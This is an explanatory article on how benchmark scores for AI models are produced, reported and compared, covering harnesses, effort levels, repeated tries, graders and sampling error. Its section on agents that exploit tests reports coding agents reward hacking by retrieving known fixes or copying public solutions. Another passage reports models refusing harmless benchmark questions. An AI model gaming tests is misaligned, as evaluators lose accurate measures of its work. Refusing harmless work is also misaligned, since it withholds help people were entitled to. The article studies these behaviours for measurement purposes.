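# Comparing AI Models Across Many Benchmarks: Reported Scores, Leaderboards and Human Baselines

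## What a benchmark score is and how a comparison table is built

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Someone gives the items to a model, scores its answers and publishes the result, usually as a percentage. The definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a benchmark is typically a test that a community of researchers has chosen as a shared framework for comparing models.

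Most readers want benchmark scores so they can compare models. They collect scores from launch announcements, research papers, leaderboards and testing organizations, put them in a table, and look for the model with the highest scores. But these sources rarely run a test in the same way, so two scores under the same heading may measure different things.

### One question, from prompt to percentage

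GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because it is simple. It has 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, and it is one split (a named part that can be scored separately) of a larger benchmark called GPQA. Each item consists of a question, its options and the letter of the correct answer. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, has used GPQA Diamond to show how much an evaluator has to decide even for a simple benchmark.

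Before a model receives a benchmark question, software called a harness pastes the question and its options into a prompt template. One of OpenAI's templates includes instructions to think step by step and to end with a line made up of "Answer:" and a letter. The template from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calls for step-by-step thinking but doesn't specify a closing line. The harness also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0 in EleutherAI's harness, 0.5 in one of OpenAI's and 1.0 in another. The harness then sends the prompt to the company hosting the model, and some hosts cut replies short or return nothing.

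The model returns text that should end in a letter. The harness finds that letter, compares it with the correct one and records a 1 or a 0. The metric is the rule that turns these marks into a score. For GPQA Diamond the metric is accuracy, which for N items and R passes through the whole set is the sum of all the marks divided by N × R. In a single pass, one question is worth about half a percentage point, and 190 right answers make 96.0%. Many published scores cannot come from a single pass through the whole set. OpenAI lists 94.6% for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, but 187 right answers give 94.4% and 188 give 94.9%, so the figure must be an average over several passes or come from a different number of questions. Epoch AI averages 16 passes for most models.

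Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, so a model can lose marks here even when its science is correct. Under this rule, an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%, while random guessing would earn about 25%.

Other benchmarks need more complex scoring. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the harness runs the model's code against a suite of tests. For the factual quiz SimpleQA, a second language model grades the answers. The harness matters most when the model works as an agent, taking many steps toward a goal, because the harness (often called a scaffold in this case) then supplies the tools and controls what the model can remember between steps. For example, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, was discarding all of the model's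 private reasoning after every move.

### Who reports the scores

A model's developer is usually the first to publish its benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a 2026 model, has a table covering six models and 40 benchmarks. According to a note, each score is the highest at any effort level. The effort level is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

An official leaderboard is a ranking kept by the benchmark's creators. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, tests models itself. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six effort levels under two harnesses. Independent testers such as Epoch AI, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run benchmarks on models that other companies built. Some include the configuration, meaning the exact model release and its settings, in the result's title. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Claude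 Fable 5.2 (max)* covers "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", Anthropic's model at its highest effort, with another model answering when Fable's safeguards block a prompt.

Some people copy scores from all of these. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) filled a table from two Anthropic system cards (the technical reports that accompany a release) and OpenAI's launch materials. In its row for the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, one cell reads "NA" and another carries a remark that the score came from a different harness. Such remarks easily get lost. The news site TNW set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures came from different harnesses.

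One organization can play several of these roles. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, 13 of which Epoch AI runs itself. For its launch table, OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude models on one health benchmark, took their results on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 from the official leaderboard's authors, and included an index that Artificial Analysis compiles. A careful compiler therefore records, for each number, who produced it, when, and under what conditions.

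Many tables also have a row for a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public and used the median number of actions among the players who completed each level as the baseline for that level.

### What identifies a score

LLaMA 65B, a model that Meta released in 2023, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different harnesses, the software used to run the benchmark and score the answers. A statement like "model X scores 85% on benchmark Y" omits the harness and most of the other details a reader needs.

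| Fact | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Which release, with which safeguards | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share their weights but score 88.0 and 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (R&D World) |
| Effort level | How much the model reasons | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, standard harness: 17.5% at low, 62.7% at maximum (ARC Prize) |
| Split | Which part of the benchmark | GPT-6 Astra on the coding test FrontierCode 1.1: 64.5% on Extended, 53.3% on Main (OpenAI) |
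| Version | Which release of the items and scoring | GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a hacking test: 100.0% on the original, 39.0% on OpenAI's edition with flaws from June–August 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Harness | Prompt, tools and memory | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort: 54.8% with the standard harness, 99.9% with one that keeps its reasoning between requests (ARC Prize) |
| Metric | What the number counts | Llama-2-7B's perplexity on one text collection: 5.47 per token, 8.79 per word (Batzner and colleagues) |
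| Number of tries | Whether one success in several attempts is enough | GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench: 88.0% in one attempt, 99.2% within four (OpenAI) |
| Date | When the test took place | The safeguards in front of a hosted model can change after the test |
| Reporter | Who ran it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond in 2024: 65% from Anthropic, 55% from Epoch AI |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error over the text and N is the text's length. Llama-2-7B's two results have the same L but different values of N, because one program counted the length in tokens, the word fragments that models read, and the other counted it in words.

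The exact model behind a score can be hard to identify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. When safeguards block a question, the tester has to decide how to score the missing answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI scored the earlier Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond in two ways. Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when a weaker Claude model answered the blocked questions, but 94th with 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure.

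Several groups have tried to specify what a complete record of a score would contain. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual triple of model, benchmark and score with a path of five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. Its example is GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, which the path identifies as accuracy on MATH-500, part of a collection that Artificial Analysis compiles. The path identifies the test, but the settings of the run still have to be recorded alongside it. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind that work, asks developers for the reasoning budget, the maximum output length, the harness and its version, and the number of attempts, among other things.

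*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts "We evaluate on SWE-bench Verified" as only a partial disclosure unless a release identifier is included. Papers must also give the number of items or state that they used the full set. This matters because a score may not cover every item. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. *Position* (2026) would also give every score a "validity window", similar to an expiry date.

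Actual records are much less complete than this. In the database that Batzner and colleagues assembled from 31 reporting formats, the average format gives the temperature for 23% of its results.

### The table and its empty cells

Models are usually compared in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is a small part of the table in OpenAI's launch post, with its rows and columns swapped to match that layout. BrowseComp tests web research, Humanity's Last Exam consists of hard academic questions, and SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. All figures are percentages.

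| Model | GPQA Diamond | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | SRE-Bench | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 91.5 | 57.2 | 88.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 90.4 | – | 55.9 | 7.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7 | – | 65.0 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 87.4 | 63.8 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7 | 90.8 | 63.6 | 12.5 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3 | – | – | – | – |

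The full table has 240 cells, 91 of which are blank. All but two of the blanks are for models from Anthropic and Google. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has scores on 8 of the 40 benchmarks.

Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. A table of every model against every benchmark would have about 3.7 million cells, so these results can fill fewer than 3% of them, and nearly every filled cell relies on a single reporting party. This is partly because of developers' habits. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined 139 model releases from 2025 and found 231 benchmarks in the announcements. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

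One reason people don't run the missing tests is that testing can be expensive. On average, running Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort costs Artificial Analysis $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task in its index. Testing GPT-6 Astra on one split of ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings.

Some tests also have to stay secret, because a model that saw the questions in training may remember the answers, a problem called contamination. Anthropic required every user of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under this rule because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

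Outside testers sometimes cannot evaluate a model because they have no access to it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time in 2026 and never released Mythos 5 to the public. Refusals can also keep a model out of a comparison. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because they declined to answer most of the questions.

Anyone who wants a fuller table therefore borrows scores from other sources. An official leaderboard may have a score that the developer didn't report, and an independent tester may have covered a model that the leaderboard lacks. Borrowing takes little effort and is often the only way to get a score, but it puts results from runs that differ in several of the nine facts above into one column. Another option is to use statistical methods that rank models from whatever scores exist.

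### What people use the tables for

OpenAI's launch post calls GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent model, and Astra leads in most rows of the post's comparison table. Claude Fable 5.1 leads on Humanity's Last Exam and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it scores 65.7 to Astra's 61.2. A buyer who cares about one kind of work would learn more from the benchmark that best matches it than from the number of rows each model wins.

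Researchers also use the tables to estimate how fast models improve, and the estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by only 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond, where little room for improvement was left, but from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index to get a steadier measure. According to its *FAQ*, the index uses Epoch AI's own runs and benchmark developers' scores, supplemented with a set of older benchmarks.

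Policy reports and regulators also use these scores. Eriksson and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, under which benchmarks help determine whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A score first published in a launch post can therefore have legal consequences.

The most widely repeated conclusion, that models have surpassed people, depends heavily on which people and which task. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, run with the harness that keeps its reasoning between requests, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. That baseline represents a member of the public playing an unfamiliar game. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees doing their own jobs, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which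 top its index.

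## How the conditions of a run change the score

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the conditions of the run. Some conditions barely matter, but others can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. Their effect depends largely on the task, because an evaluator has many more ways to help or hinder a model on a coding task with hundreds of steps than on a multiple-choice question.

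### The prompt and worked examples

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. It used high reasoning effort and varied the prompt and temperature, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with the same set-up, so the wording of the prompt may have had no effect.

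Older models were much more sensitive. In 2023, different implementations of MMLU gave LLaMA 65B the scores of 63.7 and 48.8 mentioned earlier. The implementations used slightly different prompts and different rules for determining the model's answer. One rule takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability of coming next. Another takes the complete answer, letter and text together, with the highest probability. A model can do well under the first rule and badly under the second, because the wording of an option also affects its probability.

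An evaluator can also put solved examples into the prompt or tell the model to reason step by step. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o listed its MMLU score with step-by-step reasoning, 88.7%, next to rivals' scores without it. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as its rivals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so most of GPT-4o's 1.9-point lead came from the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning can also lower scores, as it often did for Google's older PaLM model.

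Models in the same table can still get different prompts. For the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction to avoid unnecessary test files and complexity. The instruction resembles one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says it didn't optimize the wording for the test. But Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 score within 0.2 points of each other on the Main split, so even a tiny effect from the instruction could decide their order.

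### Sampling settings and the number of tries

A model's answers vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, when it should always choose the most likely next word. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

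Evaluators often let a model try each item several times, and the rule for combining the tries can matter more than the model. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a particular question correctly, and each try is independent. With five tries, four common rules give very different results:

| Rule | What earns the mark | Chance of earning it |
|---|---|---|
| Single try (pass@1) | One try is right | 60% |
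| Best of five (pass@5) | At least one of five is right | 99% |
| Majority vote | At least three of five are right | 68% |
| Every time (pass^5) | All five are right | 8% |

A majority vote raises the score on questions that the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. If the model had a 40% chance of answering correctly on a single try, the vote would lower that chance to 32%.

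Extra tries help less when a model keeps failing the same items. On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 96% within four independent attempts.

Best-of-k scores are useful when something can check the answers easily, as a test suite does for code. A company that wants to automate a task without checking every result needs to know how often the model gets all of its repeated attempts right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this, with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used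 these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants in a family right four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

This measure is very sensitive to small slips. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, its estimated chance of four successes is C(c,4)/C(6,4), the share of groups of four answers that contain only correct ones. Six correct answers give 1, but five give 5/15, or a third. One slip among a family's 24 answers therefore lowers its single-try accuracy by about 4 points and its consistency score by two thirds. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency.

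The exact scores partly reflect how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed at least once, so a random set of easy questions would probably give higher scores.

### Reasoning effort

How much more reasoning improves a score depends on the task and the model. In Humanity's First Exam, moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Low effort lowered GPT-6 Astra's overall score by 2.5 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 32.3.

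The evaluator doesn't always control the effort level. Epoch AI notes that some of the agent programs used for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fix or adjust it themselves.

Reporting the highest score at any effort level, as OpenAI does in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, adds an upward bias, because the best run is usually a lucky one. If a model is equally good at six effort levels and each run varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the six scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Rival models may be run at fewer effort levels. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was time to test only the High setting, so Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in the ARC-AGI-3 row comes from one effort level.

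The highest-scoring setting may not be available to customers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's edition of the hacking test ExploitBench had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told her it was looking into restoring the lower figure because the higher one came from an effort level that customers could not buy.

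### Tools and the harness

For agents, the harness usually affects the score more than the prompt or temperature does. Epoch AI found that switching only the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

Other tests of single models show gaps of similar size. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified: 45.9% with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same model scored 52.1% with one harness and 57.8% with another, according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). The amount of text the model had to read differed by a factor of about 65 between those two harnesses, which affects the cost for users who pay by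 the token.

The largest reported gaps need more caution because some come from small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried several harnesses on 15 tasks from tau-bench, which simulates customer service. GPT-4o's score ranged from 40.0% to 66.7%, a gap of four tasks. But when the researchers repeated one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical settings, its score rose by two tasks, from 73.3% to 86.7%, through chance alone.

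A harness can also change scores without changing the ranking. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks. Each model ran in Claude Code, in its own developer's harness and in an open-source one. The models ranked in the same order every time. Changing the harness moved a model's best score from three runs by at most 0.035 and its average over three runs by up to 0.055. I therefore expect the harness to matter most when models' scores are close or when it removes something that one model relies on.

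### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The best-known recent dispute about a harness concerns ARC-AGI-3, which compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, OpenAI examined the model's attempts and found two problems with the official harness, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

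The harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again after every move. It could still see its past moves and short notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages too. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. With this harness, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

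François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer were acceptable, but harnesses made for the benchmark were not. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as acknowledging "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, which he considered acceptable if the settings and costs were clear. An earlier test described by The Decoder shows a good reason to exclude custom harnesses. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

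ARC Prize itself ran GPT-6 Astra in September with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories, using features OpenAI built for its customers.

| Effort level | Provider Adapter | Standard harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 35.2% | 61.5 |
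| Low | 98.0% | 17.5% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 98.4% | 38.6% | 59.8 |
| High | 99.9% | 54.8% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 98.4% | 59.3% | 39.1 |
| Max | 98.6% | 62.7% | 35.9 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, saving from about $8,800 at maximum to about $28,800 at medium. It used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. Effort made little difference once the model could retain its earlier reasoning. The unexpected dip at low effort under the Standard harness is harder to interpret because ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run.

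Astra scored 62.7% when it played with the same minimal interface as every other company's model, and 99.9% when it played with the memory features that OpenAI offers to developers. A developer choosing a model will probably care more about the second figure. Someone ranking models from different companies needs either the Standard results or a table in which every model uses its own provider's features.

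OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness, and mentioned Astra's different harness in a footnote. TNW later gave 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol as the like-for-like figures. For Opus 5, which ARC Prize tested at high effort, the closest comparison is Astra's 54.8%. Even these lower scores are a very large improvement.

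Sol's 38.3% isn't directly comparable to Astra's 99.9% either, because Sol was scored on the public games and Astra on semi-private ones. It is also easy to mix scores from different conditions by accident, because ARC Prize's *Results* page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which lists 99.95% for GPT-6, 30.16% for Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6.

### The execution environment

An agent with a correct approach can also fail if its computer has too little memory and a program crashes, or if it runs out of time. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a report on Anthropic's internal experiments, found a statistically significant 6-point difference in scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least resources.

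The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used the same method to set new limits for version 4.0. They ran tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

Testers also change their own setups. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, so its default graph now leaves out the older results. Someone comparing a January score with a March score could mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress by the models.

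### The grader

Kelly and colleagues graded Humanity's First Exam with a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct, so the choice of grader probably makes little difference on easy questions with clear answers.

How missing answers were scored had a larger effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. Its consistency score was 63.0% with refusals counted as failures and would have been 67.4% without the failures they caused.

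A test suite is more predictable than a language model, but it checks only what its authors thought to test. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the independent evaluator METR asked four maintainers of the original software projects to review code written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that passed the tests. A 70% score on SWE-bench Verified means 70% of the solutions passed the tests, which is a lower standard than being ready to use.

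One row of a table can also mix versions of a test. On BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, OpenAI's launch table lists 95.9% for Astra and 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. According to a footnote, the Claude scores include three modifications from Anthropic's system card.

### Agents that exploit the test

An agent can pass a test without doing the intended work. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solution may be on the web or in the project's later history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor classified 63% of the successful solutions as having retrieved the known fix.

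Jain then removed the later history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and promotes its own benchmark, but Cursor's model Composer 2.5 fell furthest, from 74.7% to 54.0%. These drops are only rough estimates of cheating, since blocking the internet also prevents legitimate research.

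The restrictions also changed the ranking. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th to 8th among 18 model and effort combinations on SWE-bench Multilingual. Its score fell from 76.3% to 76.1%, but most of the combinations that had ranked above it lost more.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define this inflation as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In one of their examples, the task was to produce an efficient sorting procedure, and the agent received full marks for copying the best solution, which was already public. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, and where they could compare both scores, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00.

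Testers differ in how they handle runs in which a model cheats. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the repository's later history before testing on SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench's maintainers may correct a grader and rescore old runs. Other testers count any solution that passes. A model can therefore have several scores that differ only in how much cheating they include.

### The service that runs the model

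Most evaluators access a model over the internet, and the interface they use can limit what the model does. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the widely used Chat Completions format. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

When a developer releases a model's weights, many companies can host it, and some do so badly. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found score differences for all of them. Some hosts returned empty or shortened replies, and some rejected requests because of rate limits. One route to Amazon's service dropped the effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosting problems lowered the scores of the newer GLM-4.6 more than those of the established Qwen3.

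For this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally fixes such errors before publishing a score. A tester who doesn't may publish a low score that mostly reflects the host's reliability. Epoch AI considers the host the largest source of variation in results for open models.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly controlled run has a margin of error, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions someone could ask. If a model answers a proportion p of N questions correctly in a single pass, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). A score of 80% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

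The difference between two separate runs is more uncertain than either score, because both scores can be off. The two standard errors combine to √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4.0 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 times this, or about 8 points. The 6-point range Epoch AI found across prompts is below this threshold.

The margin needed to reliably tell two runs apart shrinks as scores approach 100%. At 95% on the same 198 questions, it is about 4.3 points. All six models in OpenAI's GPQA Diamond row are within 3.4 points of each other, so this test cannot reliably rank them. With 500 questions and scores near 80%, the margin is about 5 points.

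Scores on very short tests are much noisier. Forlini found that Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, dropped from 87.8% to 78% between versions of OpenAI's post. Those scores match 36 and 32 correct answers out of 41. If the test has 41 questions, the standard error at the higher score is about 5 percentage points. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points.

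Repeating a test removes only part of the error. With N questions and R passes, the squared standard error is (V + W/R)/N, where V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions and W is its average randomness on a single question. More passes shrink W/R but do not change V. If a model always gets the same 80% of questions right, 16 passes provide no more information than one. V matters when the questions stand for a wider subject such as graduate-level science, but someone interested only in these 198 questions can ignore it.

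### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models can be compared more precisely if both answered the same questions and the individual results are available. A paired test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't help to separate them.

Suppose model A answers 163 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 153, for scores of 82.3% and 77.3%. The 5-point difference is well below the threshold for separate runs. Suppose also that the results for each question show that only A was right on 14 questions and only B was right on 4. If the models were equally good, these 18 disagreements should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that A is better.

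The same totals, and so the same percentages, could also come from 40 questions that only A got right and 30 that only B got right. A 40–30 split is quite likely to happen by chance, so the evidence that A is better would be weak.

A paired test needs each model's result on every question, so it can't be run on a table of copied scores, which contains only percentages. In Humanity's First Exam, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 5.5 points on consistency. Based on the published margins of error alone, the lead would have to be about 6.7 points to be distinguishable from chance. Both models answered the same 544 questions, so a paired test on the individual results might show whether the smaller lead is also distinguishable from chance.

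## Whose number to use: developers, official leaderboards and independent testers

People who compare models usually can't run the tests themselves, so they have to choose when two published scores for the same model disagree. A common rule is to prefer the original paper to a third-party leaderboard. This avoids copying errors, but many of the larger disagreements are between organizations that each ran the test, and in those cases the original paper isn't automatically more reliable.

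"Original paper" can also mean either of two documents. The benchmark's paper describes the items, the scoring and often the human baseline, but its model scores date from the benchmark's release. The model developer's paper, launch post or system card has the first scores for a new model, and is usually what people who apply the rule mean.

### Stated conditions and copying errors

The main argument for the rule is that the original source states the conditions of the test. When OpenAI published GPT-5's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, it warned in a footnote against directly comparing scores with tools to scores without them. The post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* quotes this warning, which readers would miss on a leaderboard that copied only the scores.

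Sites can also republish scores from other sources. Wizwand's *Video Reasoning on MMMU Video*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5 at 84.6% on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos. The list labels a model called VideoChat-M1 "Ours", so the site apparently copied the list from the paper that introduced that model. Every entry is dated November 2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Readers can't tell from the page who ran the test or how much of each video GPT-5 received.

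But developers often leave out the conditions too. Reuel and colleagues checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the details needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are the temperature and maximum output length. Agent benchmarks also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. Maximum output length was missing for 95.6% and temperature for 93.9%.

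The database had scores from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the developers' entries filled 0.0% of the basic fields, and the outsiders' entries filled 16.6%. The database gets its results from automatic converters, leaderboard scrapes and volunteers, so it may have missed details such as a temperature setting mentioned deep in a system card. Even so, the stated conditions are a weaker reason to prefer developers' documents than the rule assumes.

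### What the developer chooses

A developer chooses the effort level, tools and number of attempts when it tests its own model, and these choices can change between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* lists these choices for SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems with three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 problems, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged results over 25 trials, then used maximum reasoning effort and 5 trials for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 problems and 4 trials for o3-mini, and Google averaged results over 10 trials for Gemini 3.

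Of these changes, averaging more trials only makes a score less noisy, but turning on reasoning can raise it. According to the post, only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were comparable with each other in one table of the Opus 4.6 system card. The post's author doesn't blame bad intentions, because the weeks before a launch are chaotic and a team that loses some trials to technical problems may report the rest instead of delaying the release.

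Developers usually report scores for competing models too, often without testing those models themselves. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Only 8 reran the comparison models under one setup, and 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight included any third-party evaluation. The Mistral 7B report is one of the better examples, because Mistral reran every comparison model with its own software.

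Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random from 64 that the documentation of a popular software library links to, so the review doesn't cover closed models such as GPT and Claude. Two language models classified the reports, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. A script confirmed that the passages they quoted exist, but no human has checked the classifications. The first two models agreed well when classifying reruns, copied scores and third-party tests. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.73 and 0.88.

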